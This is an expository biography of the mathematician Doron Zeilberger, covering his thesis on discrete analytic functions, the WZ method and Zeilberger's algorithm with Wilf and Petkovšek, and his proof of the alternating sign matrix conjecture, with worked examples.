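# Doron Zeilberger: his career from the Weizmann Institute to Rutgers

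## Education, doctorate and university posts

Doron Zeilberger (born in Haifa on July 2, 1950) is an Israeli-American mathematician who works mainly in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections of objects. He has been Board of Governors Professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey since 2001. He and the American mathematician Herbert Wilf developed algorithms that let a computer prove a large class of formulas on its own, and the American Mathematical Society gave them its Steele Prize for this work in 1998. In the *Curriculum Vitae of Doron Zeilberger*, last updated in March 2026, he lists experimental mathematics and computer algebra ahead of combinatorics among his research interests. Mansour (2021) quotes him in *Interview with Doron Zeilberger* as dedicating his research to "teaching computers to do mathematics". He trained in analysis, the mathematics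 of limits and continuous change, and moved into counting problems only in the years after his doctorate.

### Basic terms

The binomial coefficient C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, four people can form six different pairs, so C(4,2) = 6. Many counting problems break down into such choices, so their answers are sums of binomial coefficients. In *Joe Gallian's Interview with Doron Zeilberger* (2007), Zeilberger explained that these sums often produce surprising identities.

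An identity is an equation that holds for every value of its variables. One of the oldest is C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,n) = 2^n. For n = 4, the left side is 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 16. Both sides give the number of possible selections from n objects. The left side adds up the number of selections of each size, while the right side multiplies together the two choices for each object, to take it or leave it.

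A recurrence is a rule that gives each term of a sequence from earlier terms. For example, the binomial coefficients obey C(n,k) = C(n-1,k-1) + C(n-1,k), since a selection of k things from n either includes the last thing or leaves it out. Two sequences with the same recurrence and the same starting values are identical, because the recurrence determines every later term. Computer algebra software, such as Maple, manipulates formulas as well as numbers, and does so exactly. It keeps 1/3 as a fraction and can expand (1+x)^50 without giving x a value.

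### London, Rehovot and Harry Dym

Zeilberger received a B.Sc. with First Class Honours from the University of London in 1972 and a Ph.D. from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel, in 1976. He does not say in his CV whether he was an external student at London, one who prepares elsewhere and sits the university's examinations.

In 1971, before he had a degree, Zeilberger was the fourth author of a paper on numerical integration, the estimation of the area under a curve from its height at a few chosen points. *On the error in the numerical integration of Chebyshev polynomials* (Nicholson, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 1971) described a general method for computing the exact error in certain estimates of this kind when the curve is a given polynomial, and applied it to the Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family in approximation theory.

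Zeilberger's doctoral supervisor, Harry Dym (1938–2024), came to mathematics from electrical engineering. According to the Weizmann Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024), Dym earned his doctorate at MIT in 1965 and returned to Weizmann in 1972 as a founding member of its Department of Pure Mathematics. By 1973 Dym's focus had shifted from probability to analysis. Zeilberger chose him because of one article on de Branges spaces, which are spaces of functions of a complex variable. He told Mansour that the subject was officially analysis but had a beautiful algebraic structure. He did not end up working on it. He also remembered Yakar Kannai, another of his teachers at Weizmann, as inspiring.

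Dym suggested another continuous problem. Zeilberger planned to solve the corresponding problem on a grid of separate points, then shrink the grid spacing to zero and recover the continuous answer as a limit. He became absorbed in the grid version and abandoned the original problem before reaching the limit. By his own account, he "fell in love with the discrete". He says that he never liked the continuous, least of all the real numbers as they are usually taught. This preference has since become a philosophical position. In *Ultrafinitism*, Zeilberger (2026) holds that the physical and mathematical universes are both finite and that infinity is an unnecessary fiction. It is hard to tell from interviews given more than forty years later how much of this he already believed as a student in the 1970s.

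### The thesis on discrete analytic functions

Zeilberger called his thesis "New Approaches and Results in the Theory of Discrete Analytic Functions". His web page *Doron Zeilberger's Ph.D* links to published versions of four chapters and two appendices, so most of the thesis also appeared in journals.

The ordinary theory begins by treating a point of the plane, with coordinates x and y, as a single complex number z = x + iy, where i^2 = -1. A function f of z is analytic if it has a derivative at every point, and the same derivative whichever direction one moves in. Now keep only the points whose coordinates are whole numbers. Arbitrarily small moves no longer exist, so the definition has to compare two finite ones. Take a unit square of the grid, with corners z, z+1, z+1+i and z+i. A function is discrete analytic if, on every such square, its rate of change along one diagonal equals its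 rate of change along the other:

[f(z+1+i) - f(z)] / (1+i) = [f(z+i) - f(z+1)] / (i-1)

*Discrete analytic Schur functions* (2021) traces this condition to the French mathematician Jacqueline Ferrand. In *Discrete analytic functions of exponential growth* (1977), Zeilberger cites her 1944 article and a 1956 article by R. J. Duffin, who developed the theory further. The condition preserves a central fact of the classical theory. A function f is discrete analytic exactly when, for every closed walk along grid edges, the products of each step and the average of f at its two ends add up to zero.

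The function z^2 passes the test. For any two points a and b, (a^2 - b^2)/(a - b) = a + b, and both pairs of opposite corners of a square have the sum 2z + 1 + i, so the two rates of change are equal. The function z^3 fails on the square with z = 0, where the rate is (1+i)^3/(1+i) = (1+i)^2 = 2i along one diagonal and (i^3 - 1)/(i - 1) = i along the other. All higher powers also fail on this square.

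Classical analysis builds functions from powers of z by adding up series such as 1 + z + z^2/2 + z^3/6 + ..., but on the grid the powers beyond z^2 are not discrete analytic. The product of two discrete analytic functions also need not be discrete analytic, as z and z^2 show. A theory of discrete analytic functions therefore needs its own polynomials to replace the powers.

Such polynomials exist. *On discrete analytic functions* (2012) proves a theorem, originating with Duffin, that every polynomial on the whole numbers of the horizontal axis extends to exactly one discrete analytic polynomial on the whole grid. If the extension need not be a polynomial, there are infinitely many. For x^3 the polynomial extension is z^3 - iy. On the first square, the correction -iy changes both rates to (-1 + 3i)/2, so the condition holds. But z^3 - iy is only one candidate, because adding any multiple of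 z still gives a discrete analytic cubic. For example, adding z/2 gives z^3 + (x - iy)/2.

The choice of basis, a list of polynomials from which all the others can be built, matters for infinite series because a list that is adequate for finite sums can be awkward for series. Almost half a century after the thesis, Alpay, Kazi and colleagues were still using and extending the theory in *Rational Discrete Analytic Functions on a Rhombic Lattice* (2023). They credit Zeilberger with the first basis suited to "power" series expansions, and build their own by imitating the exponential function. When e^(tz) is expanded in powers of t, the coefficients are the ordinary powers of z, each divided by a factorial. When a discrete counterpart of e^(tz) is expanded in the same way, the coefficients are "pseudo-powers" that obey the discrete condition. Alpay and colleagues also replace ordinary multiplication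 with the convolution product, under which the product of two discrete analytic polynomials is again a discrete analytic polynomial.

Four of Zeilberger's 1977 papers have discrete analytic functions in their titles, including one written with Dym. A fifth paper from that year is "Binary operations in the set of solutions of a partial difference equation". Such an operation combines two solutions into a third, whereas the ordinary product of two solutions need not be a solution.

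### From difference equations to counting

The diagonal condition is an example of a partial difference equation, which relates the values of a function at neighbouring points of a grid. In the late 1970s Zeilberger turned from this equation to the whole class. *The Discrete Analog of the Malgrange-Ehrenpreis Theorem* (Zeilberger 2011) gives the general form for equations with constant coefficients, which add finitely many copies of the function, each shifted by a fixed step and multiplied by a constant. The discrete Laplace operator, for instance, subtracts the average of the four neighbouring values from the value at each point. Zeilberger wrote the note in memory of Leon Ehrenpreis, an analyst of partial differential equations, whom he called a "great mentor and influencer" in a memorial lecture (Zeilberger 2010). Zeilberger's 1978 papers included a new proof of one of Ehrenpreis's theorems.

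The theorem in the 2011 note is that every nonzero operator of this kind has a fundamental solution, meaning a function that the operator turns into 1 at the origin and 0 everywhere else. Zeilberger constructs such a function in one of his two proofs. He multiplies each value of the unknown function by a monomial marking its position and adds up the products. This turns the difference equation into an equation between series, which he solves by division.

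A small example shows why this leads to combinatorics. Let F(m,n) be the number of ways to walk m blocks east and n blocks north through a city grid. The last block goes either east or north, so F(m,n) = F(m-1,n) + F(m,n-1) everywhere except at the start, where F = 1. This recurrence is also a partial difference equation with a 1 at the origin. Multiplying each F(m,n) by x^m y^n and adding the results gives a sum S that satisfies (1 - x - y)S = 1, so S = 1/(1 - x - y). Expanding this fraction gives F(m,n) = C(m+n,m), so the fundamental solution of this operator is the table of binomial coefficients.

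By 1980 he was publishing applications of the method to counting problems. One paper from that year is titled "Partial difference equations in m1 ≥ ... ≥ mn ≥ 0 and their applications to combinatorics". With two variables, the inequalities confine the walker to points at least as far east as north. Of the 20 walks to the point (3,3), only 5 stay inside that region. There are likewise 5 ways to count three votes for each of two candidates so that the first never trails. Problems of this type are called ballot problems. Another 1980 paper used lattice walks to count the rearrangements of a collection with repeated elements. From 1981 on, nearly all the titles in his publication list are combinatorial.

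Joseph Gillis, whom Zeilberger calls his mentor in *Favorite Links of Doron Zeilberger*, had also come to combinatorics from analysis. Gillis edited *Gilyonot Lematematika*, a Hebrew mathematics magazine for high-school students and amateurs, and started the Israeli mathematical olympiad. In *How Joe Gillis Discovered Combinatorial Special Function Theory*, Zeilberger (1993) tells a story he got from Gillis. In 1928, in his last year at school, Gillis studied the derangement problem, which asks how many ways there are to put letters into addressed envelopes so that every letter goes to the wrong address. He allowed several interchangeable letters per address, found no formula for three addresses, and settled for recurrences from which he could compute a table. In 1960, by then an applied mathematician, he needed integrals of products of three Laguerre polynomials, a family that arises in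 mathematical physics. There was again no formula, but he and George Weiss found recurrences. Around 1975, while leafing through the 1960 paper, Gillis recognised the recurrences he had found at school.

Since the starting values also matched, the two quantities were equal, up to a sign that depends on the degrees. For example, with one letter for each of three addresses there are 2 derangements, and the corresponding integral, of (1-x)^3 e^(-x) from zero to infinity, is -2. Gillis then wrote a paper with Shimon Even that Zeilberger considers the start of the field of combinatorial special functions. After a referee reminded him that Euler, Gauss and Jacobi had already connected combinatorics with the theory of functions, Zeilberger narrowed the claim to the classical special functions of mathematical physics. Zeilberger later wrote three papers with Gillis, published in 1983 and 1988.

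### University posts

For six years after the doctorate Zeilberger moved almost annually. Zeilberger lists these appointments in his CV, which has no entry for the year between the Ph.D. and Princeton:

| Years | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1978 | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | Member |
| 1978–1979 | Georgia Institute of Technology | Visiting Assistant Professor |
| 1979–1980 | University of Illinois, Urbana | Visiting Lecturer |
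| 1980–1982 | Weizmann Institute of Science | Senior Scientist |
| 1982–1983 | University of Pennsylvania | Lecturer |
| 1983–1988 | Drexel University | Associate Professor |
| 1988–1990 | Drexel University | Professor |
| 1990–1999 | Temple University | Professor |
| 2000–2001 | Temple University | Laura H. Carnell Professor |
| from 2001 | Rutgers University, New Brunswick | Board of Governors Professor |

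He also returned to the Institute for Advanced Study in the fall of 1993 and held three one-month visiting professorships in Strasbourg. He spent seven years at Drexel, in Philadelphia, and became a full professor there, though short biographies often leave Drexel out. His research grants from those years were still for combinatorics done by hand. The first, for 1984 to 1986, was for "Proving Identities by Combinatorial Methods". Computers first appeared in the title of one of his grants in 1992.

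### The q-Dyson proof and the Ford Award

In 1983 Zeilberger and David Bressoud won 50 dollars from Richard Askey and George Andrews for proving the q-Dyson conjecture. The original conjecture came from the physicist Freeman Dyson, and in 1982 Zeilberger had published a combinatorial proof of it. Take variables x1, ..., xn and a whole number for each of them, a1, ..., an. For every ordered pair of different variables form the factor 1 - xi/xj, raise it to the power ai, and multiply all these factors together. The result is a long sum in which most terms contain variables, but in some of them everything cancels and only a number remains. According to Dyson's formula, these numbers add up to

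(a1 + ... + an)! / (a1! ... an!)

where m! means 1 · 2 · ... · m. The formula also gives the number of ways to arrange in a row a1 objects of one kind, a2 of another, and so on. With two variables and both powers equal to 1, the product (1 - x/y)(1 - y/x) is 2 - x/y - y/x. The constant term is 2, and two different letters do have two arrangements, ab and ba.

Andrews's version has an extra variable, q. Each power of a factor becomes a product of slightly different factors containing q, q^2 and so on, and on the other side each whole number m becomes 1 + q + ... + q^(m-1). In the small example the product is now (1 - x/y)(1 - qy/x), with constant term 1 + q. Setting q = 1 gives the old answer, but the polynomial also counts the arrangements by how many pairs of letters are out of alphabetical order, which is none in ab and one in ba. In a paper published in 1985, Bressoud and Zeilberger proved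 that the pattern holds for any number of variables and any powers. Askey paid again in 1986 and 1987 for proofs of two cases of a related family of conjectures by Ian Macdonald. The combinatorialist Xavier Viennot awarded ten bottles of wine for an explicit one-to-one matching between two kinds of tree diagrams.

The Mathematical Association of America gave Zeilberger the 1990 Lester R. Ford Award, a 500-dollar prize for exposition, for a 1989 article in the *American Mathematical Monthly* on a proof by Kathy O'Hara. She proved that the coefficients of every Gaussian polynomial, the q-version of a binomial coefficient, are unimodal, meaning that they rise to the middle, perhaps with level stretches, and then fall without rising again. For C(4,2) = 6 the polynomial is 1 + q + 2q^2 + q^3 + q^4, and its coefficients 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 count the six arrangements of aabb by the number of pairs out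 of order. For C(6,3) = 20 the coefficients are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1.

Anyone can check a single case by writing out the list, but covering all n and k at once is difficult. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. O'Hara's proof was new because it was constructive, working explicitly with the objects that the coefficients count. Zeilberger's article brought her argument to the *Monthly*'s wide readership. He also published what he called "one line proofs" of special cases, for k = 3 and 4 in 1987 and for every k below 20 in 1989.

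## Automatic proofs of identities with Herbert Wilf and Marko Petkovšek

Until about 1990, every binomial coefficient identity needed its own proof. Mathematicians proved some by counting the same objects in two ways, some by manipulating series, and many by a trick that worked for one identity and no other. As Zeilberger told Gallian, any new identity of this kind was publishable, and so was a new proof of an old one. The example he gave was Dixon's identity, which is more than a century old:

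sum of (-1)^k C(2n,n+k)^3 over k from -n to n = (3n)!/n!^3

The left side is the sum of the cubes of the binomial coefficients C(2n,0), ..., C(2n,2n), with alternating signs chosen so that the middle term is positive. For n = 1 the coefficients are 1, 2, 1 and the sum is -1 + 8 - 1 = 6, which is 3!/1. For n = 2 it is 1 - 64 + 216 - 64 + 1 = 90, which is 720/8. The right side, as in Dyson's formula, counts arrangements, in this case of n copies each of three letters, and it is hard to see why the alternating sum of cubes should give the same number.

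### Sister Celine's method

Automatic proofs of identities grew out of a method in Sister Mary Celine Fasenmyer's 1945 doctoral thesis. Petkovšek, Wilf and Zeilberger (1997), in the online edition of *A=B*, call it the "intellectual progenitor" of the computer methods.

Fasenmyer wanted recurrences for polynomials given by sums. Let F(n,k) be the summand, the expression summed over k. She assumed that a few neighbouring values, such as F(n,k), F(n+1,k), F(n,k+1) and F(n+1,k+1), satisfy a recurrence whose unknown coefficients depend on n but not on k. The method applies when F is a hypergeometric term, meaning that its ratio to each neighbour is a quotient of two polynomials. Dividing the assumed recurrence by F(n,k) and clearing denominators leaves a polynomial in k. Setting each of its coefficients to zero gives linear equations for the unknowns. If the only solution is all zeros, one includes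 more neighbours and tries again.

For F(n,k) = C(n,k), the method produces C(n+1,k+1) = C(n,k) + C(n,k+1). Since the coefficients do not depend on k, summing over all k gives the recurrence S(n+1) = 2S(n), where S(n) is the sum of C(n,k) over k.

Zeilberger realised that such recurrences could prove identities, since it is enough to check that both sides satisfy the same recurrence and have the same starting values. He published this idea while at the Weizmann Institute, first in a one-page paper of 1981, "All binomial identities are verifiable", and then at length in "Sister Celine's technique and its generalizations" (1982). In practice the method was slow. It has to solve for nine unknown coefficients for C(n,k)^2, and Petkovšek and colleagues warn that it would take "either an immense computer or immense patience" for C(n,k)^3.

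Two papers from 1990, when Zeilberger was at Drexel, widened the method and made it faster. One put it into the framework of holonomic functions, which, roughly, satisfy enough linear recurrences or differential equations for finitely many starting values to determine them. Adding or multiplying two such functions gives another one, so the framework covers integrals and the special functions of physics as well as binomial sums. The other contained the fast procedure now known as Zeilberger's algorithm.

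### A WZ proof in full

By then Zeilberger was collaborating with Herbert Wilf (1931–2012), who taught at the University of Pennsylvania for 46 years. According to Chung, Greene and Hutchinson's *Herbert S. Wilf (1931–2012)*, Wilf worked first in numerical analysis, then in complex analysis, and turned to combinatorics after hearing a talk by Gian-Carlo Rota in 1965. He had been programming since 1954, when he spent a summer working on an IBM mainframe in the display window of the company's New York headquarters.

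In *The Steele Prize of the American Mathematical Society*, Wilf recalls reading Zeilberger's computer proof of a major identity during the quiet days after a semester, when he used to read preprints. He noticed that first dividing the identity by its right side made Zeilberger's recurrence symmetric in n and k. In *Doron Zeilberger's Response to the Award of the 1998 Steele Prize*, Zeilberger (1998) dates Wilf's excited phone call to 11:05 p.m. on December 24, 1988. Wilf and Zeilberger published the method in 1990 and extended it to multiple sums and integrals in 1992.

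The identity C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,n) = 2^n shows how it works. Dividing by the right side gives the terms F(n,k) = C(n,k)/2^n, which should add up to 1 for every n. The computer supplies one short formula, the certificate:

R(n,k) = -k/(2(n+1-k))

Now let G = RF. Since C(n,k) · k/(n+1-k) = C(n,k-1), this simplifies to G(n,k) = -C(n,k-1)/2^(n+1), a form that also makes sense at k = n+1, where R would divide by zero. The equation to check is

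F(n+1,k) - F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) - G(n,k)

Two expressions that satisfy it are a WZ pair. Multiplying through by 2^(n+1) turns the equation into

C(n+1,k) - 2C(n,k) = -C(n,k) + C(n,k-1)

which is the familiar recurrence C(n+1,k) = C(n,k) + C(n,k-1) with its terms rearranged. For n = 4 and k = 2, the left side of the WZ equation is 10/32 - 6/16 = -1/16, and the right side is -6/32 + 4/32 = -1/16.

The last step is to sum the equation over all k. On the right, every value of G occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except the two ends, where G is zero. The sum of F(n+1,k) therefore equals the sum of F(n,k), so the total doesn't depend on n. For n = 0 the only nonzero term is F(0,0) = 1, so the total is always 1, and multiplying by 2^n gives the identity.

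Every WZ proof follows these lines, with a different F and a different R. For the identity that the squares C(n,k)^2 add up to C(2n,n), the certificate is

R(n,k) = (k/(n+1-k))^2 · (2k-3n-3)/(4n+2)

This is why Wilf and Zeilberger (1990) could call their paper *Rational functions certify combinatorial identities*. A rational function is a quotient of two polynomials. Readers do not need to trust the computer, because anyone can check R by routine algebra, regardless of how the computer found it. Penn's Mathematics Department stressed this point in *Herb Wilf wins 1998 AMS Steele Prize*, because many mathematicians were reluctant to accept results that rested on thousands of unchecked computer operations.

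A WZ pair often yields a second identity. In this example, summing the same equation over n instead of k shows that the numbers C(n,k-1)/2^(n+1) for n = 0, 1, 2, ... add up to 1 for every integer k ≥ 1. For k = 2, this gives 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + 4/32 + ... = 1.

### Zeilberger's algorithm

A WZ proof starts by dividing both sides of an identity by the right side, so it requires the answer in advance, but Zeilberger's algorithm, also called creative telescoping, requires only the sum. It builds on an algorithm by the programmer Bill Gosper, which decides whether a hypergeometric term t(k) can be written as a difference g(k+1) - g(k), where g is also hypergeometric. If it can, the sum of any consecutive terms is the difference between two values of g.

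Many summands fail Gosper's test. C(n,k) fails because no formula of this type gives the sum of the first few binomial coefficients in a row, even though the whole row adds up to 2^n. Petkovšek and colleagues compare this to the bell curve e^(-t^2), which has no elementary antiderivative although the total area under it is the square root of π.

Zeilberger applied the test to a combination of F(n,k), F(n+1,k) and so on, with coefficients still to be found. For S(n), the sum of C(n,k)^2 over all k, the steps are:

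1. Start with two terms. Look for a0 and a1, which may depend on n but not on k, and an expression G such that a0 C(n,k)^2 + a1 C(n+1,k)^2 = G(n,k+1) - G(n,k).
2. Use Gosper's method to narrow down G. Here it must have the form b(k) C(n,k-1)^2, where b is an unknown polynomial in k. Dividing by C(n,k)^2 and clearing denominators gives (n+1-k)^2 b(k+1) - k^2 b(k) = a0(n+1-k)^2 + a1(n+1)^2.
3. Find the highest degree that b could have. In this case it is 1, so b(k) = c0 + c1 k.
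4. Compare the coefficients of k^2, k and 1 on the two sides. This gives a0 = -(2n+1)c1, 2(c0 + c1) = (n+1)c1 + 2a0, and c0 + c1 = a0 + a1. There are three equations for four unknowns, so one of them is free. Choosing c1 = 2 gives a0 = -2(2n+1), a1 = n+1 and c0 = -3(n+1). Had there been no solution, the algorithm would have started again with one more term.
5. Add up over all k. The right side cancels as before.

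The result is

(n+1)S(n+1) = 2(2n+1)S(n)

Starting from S(0) = 1, the recurrence produces 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on. These are the numbers C(2n,n), which obey the same recurrence, so the algorithm leads to both the answer and its proof. Dixon's sum, D(n), is just as routine. It satisfies (n+1)^2 D(n+1) = 3(3n+1)(3n+2) D(n), which with D(0) = 1 gives D(n) = (3n)!/n!^3.

### Petkovšek's algorithm

A recurrence with two terms, like these, leads straight to a formula by repeated multiplication. The sum of the cubes C(n,k)^3 is harder. It begins 1, 2, 10, 56, and Zeilberger's algorithm finds a recurrence with three terms:

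(n+2)^2 S(n+2) = (7n^2+21n+16) S(n+1) + 8(n+1)^2 S(n)

People had searched for a simple formula for many years. The recurrence makes it easy to compute the sum for any n, but does not show whether such a formula exists.

Marko Petkovšek (1955–2023), a Slovenian mathematician, supplied the method for deciding this. In 1990 he was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and, as he recalls in the tribute to Wilf edited by Chung and colleagues, thought he had no good results. He had hoped to find a much larger class of solutions to recurrences, but had found only the hypergeometric ones. He sent Wilf some corrections to a textbook and mentioned his algorithm as an afterthought. Wilf replied at once that it was the missing piece of the puzzle.

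The algorithm, called Hyper, searches for solutions in which the ratio of consecutive terms is a quotient of two polynomials. The factors of the recurrence's first and last coefficients limit these polynomials to a finite list of candidates, which the computer tests one by one. For the cubes, the only candidates are 8^n and (-1)^n, each multiplied by a polynomial in n. Substituting either into the recurrence and comparing the highest powers of n shows that the polynomial would need degree -1, which is impossible. The sum of the cubes therefore has no closed form, which Petkovšek and colleagues define as a sum of a fixed number of hypergeometric terms.

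### Limits and objections

The guarantees apply to "proper" hypergeometric terms, which are essentially products and quotients of factorials such as (2n-k)!, multiplied by powers and a polynomial. There are versions for q-identities, integrals and multiple sums. A 1968 theorem by Richardson shows that no algorithm can decide every identity, even among formulas built from a single variable, the rational numbers, π, ln 2, sines, exponentials and absolute values.

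Zeilberger's algorithm always finds a recurrence for a proper term if it runs long enough. No theorem guarantees that the WZ method will succeed, but Petkovšek and colleagues report that it worked for all but a handful of the hundreds of identities tried. A sum without a closed form may still have a simple formula of another kind. For example, the number of derangements of n letters is the whole number nearest to n!/e.

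The amount of computation is a more practical limit. The book gives a family of sums with one-term answers, C(tn+1,n) for t = 3, 4, 5 and so on. Zeilberger's algorithm does not find the shortest recurrence for these sums. Its recurrence has order two for t = 3, four for t = 4 and six for t = 5. For t = 3, Hyper can still recover the answer, but its running time can grow exponentially with the degree of the coefficients. Certificates can also become unwieldy. One for a determinant formula contains a polynomial with about 850 terms.

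Even a short certificate may explain little. The squares C(n,k)^2 add up to C(2n,n) because their sum counts the ways to choose n people from n women and n men. If k of those chosen are women, there are C(n,k) ways to choose the women and C(n,n-k) = C(n,k) ways to choose the men. Adding up over k counts every possible choice. Nothing in the certificate corresponds to this explanation. Petkovšek and colleagues include a version of this argument and call it "a really nice proof". They also promise never to claim that computer proofs are better than human ones, though a footnote adds "Well, hardly ever."

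Zeilberger's answer to critics was more combative. He told Gallian that people called computer proofs "cheating" and no fun, but that mathematics was "science not sport" and he enjoyed teaching a computer to prove theorems more than proving them himself. This does not really answer the objection about insight. He conceded more in his 1998 response, writing that WZ theory had taught him that computers alone could not yet create the most beautiful mathematics, and that people did much better work with them.

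There is some evidence that the method can guide human thought. George Andrews did not explicitly use Zeilberger's program to prove Capparelli's conjecture, a statement about ways of writing whole numbers as sums. But in its citation for Zeilberger's Euler Medal, the Institute of Combinatorics and its Applications (2004) quotes him as saying that he could not have found the proof without knowing the principle behind the WZ method.

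### The book and the software

In September 1993, over dinner at a conference in Ithaca, New York, Wilf proposed that the three of them write a book. He drafted a plan of nine chapters and wrote five of them, while Petkovšek and Zeilberger wrote two each. Their names are listed alphabetically, but Petkovšek considered Wilf the principal author. Wilf hurried the others along because he worried that someone else might publish first. The book, *A = B*, came out in December 1995 with a 1996 copyright date.

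The book opens with an exercise that the Stanford computer scientist Donald Knuth set in 1968: "Develop computer programs for simplifying sums that involve binomial coefficients." He rated its difficulty 50, the highest on his scale. Knuth also wrote the foreword, in which he said that "Science is what we understand well enough to explain to a computer" and that art is everything else. The day before writing it, he had used the new methods on a sum whose first values, 1, 8, 88 and 1088, he had not recognised. The program gave him a recurrence within minutes.

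A K Peters, the publisher of *A=B*, allowed the whole book to go online for free. Zeilberger thought this made little difference to sales, since it lost some buyers and gained others. The terms on *Download the Book "A=B"* permit copying for education but not for profit.

Readers could also download Zeilberger's Maple package EKHAD, which shares its name with the computer he had begun to list as an author of short proofs. Peter Paule and Markus Schorn in Linz wrote a version of his algorithm for the rival system Mathematica. Maple's standard summation packages later included the algorithms, as Zeilberger notes in his CV, and *Mathematical Reviews* gave "Gosper's and Zeilberger's algorithms" their own subject code. Ian Wanless, in his review *"A=B" by Marko Petkovšek, Herbert S. Wilf and Doron Zeilberger*, compared the change to the revolution in symbolic integration almost three decades earlier.

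### The 1998 Steele Prize

On January 8, 1998, in Baltimore, the American Mathematical Society gave Wilf and Zeilberger, who was by then at Temple University, the Leroy P. Steele Prize for Seminal Contribution to Research for their 1990 paper. The selection committee included Richard Askey, who had paid for several of Zeilberger's earlier prizes himself. According to the Society's citation, their "remarkably simple idea" had already changed a part of mathematics for experts and for advanced users outside the field.

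Wilf and Zeilberger both shared the credit for their Steele Prize with Fasenmyer and Gosper, and Zeilberger wrote that Gosper deserved it even more than they did. Wilf compared working with Zeilberger to "working with a huge fountain of hormones", which might stimulate you to do your best or might drown you. Zeilberger was most pleased for the subject. He wrote that combinatorics had once been a slum of mathematics, and binomial coefficient identities "a slum squared". According to the biographical note with his response, he had won a total of 2,600 dollars from mathematics, including his half of the 4,000-dollar prize.

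## The alternating sign matrix proof and the computer listed as co-author

A WZ certificate is short enough for any reader to check, but Zeilberger's alternating sign matrix proof, written in the same years, was so long that almost 90 people shared the work of checking it. During those years he also began to list his computer as an author.

### The conjecture

An alternating sign matrix is a square table of 0s, 1s and -1s in which every row and every column sums to 1 and its nonzero entries alternate in sign. In his slides *The history of alternating sign matrices*, Krattenthaler writes out the seven of size 3, in which a dot stands for 0 below:

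```
1 . .   1 . .   . 1 .   . 1 .   . . 1   . . 1   .  1  .
. 1 .   . . 1   1 . .   . . 1   1 . .   . 1 .   1 -1  1
. . 1   . 1 .   . . 1   1 . .   . 1 .   1 . .   .  1  .
```

Six of them contain no -1. These are the permutation matrices, with a single 1 in each row and column, and there are n! of them for size n. Once -1 is allowed, the counts for sizes 1 to 6 are 1, 2, 7, 42, 429 and 7436. Around 1980 William Mills, David Robbins and Howard Rumsey conjectured that the number for size n is

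product of (3j+1)!/(n+j)! over j from 0 to n-1

For n = 3 the factors are 1!/3! = 1/6, 4!/4! = 1 and 7!/5! = 42, and their product is 7.

Robbins (1942–2003) worked with Mills and Rumsey at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton. The matrices came out of his work with Rumsey on determinants. The determinant of a table with rows a, b and c, d is ad - bc, and a rule due to Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, builds larger determinants from smaller ones. Robbins and Rumsey replaced the minus sign in the rule with a variable λ, so the small case became ad + λbc. The ordinary determinant of a table with rows a, b, c; d, e, f; and g, h, i has six terms, one for each permutation matrix of size 3. The new version has a seventh, λ(1+λ)bdfh/e. This term corresponds to the matrix with the -1, where the four 1s mark the letters to multiply and the -1 marks the letter to divide by.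 Setting λ = -1 removes the term and restores the ordinary determinant.

George Andrews had already come across the numbers 1, 2, 7, 42, 429 in the 1970s while counting plane partitions, or stacks of cubes in a corner. As Bressoud recalls in *My Mathematical Journey*, this connection helped Mills, Robbins and Rumsey prove a famous conjecture of Ian Macdonald about such stacks, but they could not prove their own conjectures. Robbins found the conjectures about these matrices so simple that he wondered how mathematicians could "bear the pain of living" without knowing why they were true.

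Zeilberger heard the conjecture from Robbins in 1982, at a meeting at Oberwolfach, the German mathematical research centre. He later published an article called "Dave Robbins's Art of Guessing", and he told Mansour that Robbins was one of his great heroes.

### Gog and Magog

In *Proof of the Alternating Sign Matrix Conjecture*, Zeilberger (1995) proved the conjectured formula indirectly, by showing that there are as many matrices of size n as there are piles of cubes in a certain highly symmetric family. This was enough because Andrews had recently proved that the same formula counts those piles.

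Both families can be written as triangles of whole numbers. Each row of a matrix's triangle lists the columns that contain a 1 after adding up the first row, then the first two rows, and so on. The matrix with the -1 gives the sums 0 1 0, then 1 0 1, then 1 1 1, so its triangle has the rows 2, then 1 3, then 1 2 3. Zeilberger called these Gog triangles and the ones for the piles Magog triangles, after the biblical names. A Magog triangle of size 3 has rows of three, two and one numbers. The number in position j of a row is at least 1 and at most j, rows never decrease from left to right, and columns never increase from top to bottom. There are three such triangles if the middle number of the top row is 1 and four if it is 2, which again makes seven.

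Zeilberger proved a more general statement, which he considered easier. Keep only the first k columns of each Gog triangle and the first k rows of each Magog triangle, and count the different trapezoids that remain. The two counts are always equal. For n = 5 and k = 3 there are 387 trapezoids of each kind, compared with 429 full triangles. The argument runs as follows:

1. Fix the numbers along one edge of a trapezoid. The number of trapezoids with that edge satisfies a recurrence in several variables, one of the partial difference equations that Zeilberger had studied in the 1970s.
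2. Write down an algebraic expression whose constant term obeys the same recurrence and has the same starting values. The constant term must then equal the count. Adding up over all possible edges gives one formula for Gog and another for Magog.
3. Show that the two formulas agree. Renaming the variables does not change a constant term, so Zeilberger could replace an unwieldy expression with its average over all renamings, which is far more symmetric.

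The simplest case is k = 1. For n = 3, the Magog trapezoids are then the five rows 111, 112, 113, 122 and 123, and the formula gives their number as the constant term of (1-2x)/(x^2(1-x)^5). Since 1/(1-x)^5 begins 1 + 5x + 15x^2, the constant term is 15 - 10 = 5.

Zeilberger called partial difference equations, which he had learned from Duffin's writings, his "first love", and constant terms, familiar from the q-Dyson proof, his third. He used Maple to conjecture and then test practically every lemma in the proof.

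### Almost 90 checkers

Zeilberger finished the first version in December 1992. The journal's referee, who turned out to be Robbins, kept finding gaps. In the final paper, Zeilberger blamed him for years spent "proving (which was fun) and then debugging (which was no fun!)".

The July 1995 version arranges the proof as a tree. Lemma 1, the statement about trapezoids, is at the top and depends on five sublemmas, which depend on others, down to a sixth level below the lemma. Zeilberger asked for volunteers and gave each one or more pieces to check. A checker confirmed only that a statement followed from the ones directly beneath it. If every such step is right, the whole proof is right, even if nobody has read all of it.

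Andrews, Dominique Foata and Warren Johnson checked Lemma 1 in this sense. Donald Knuth and Jonathan Borwein together checked a statement at the lowest level, and Robbins also checked one. David Bressoud, who is listed first, had by then checked everything except two of the five main branches.

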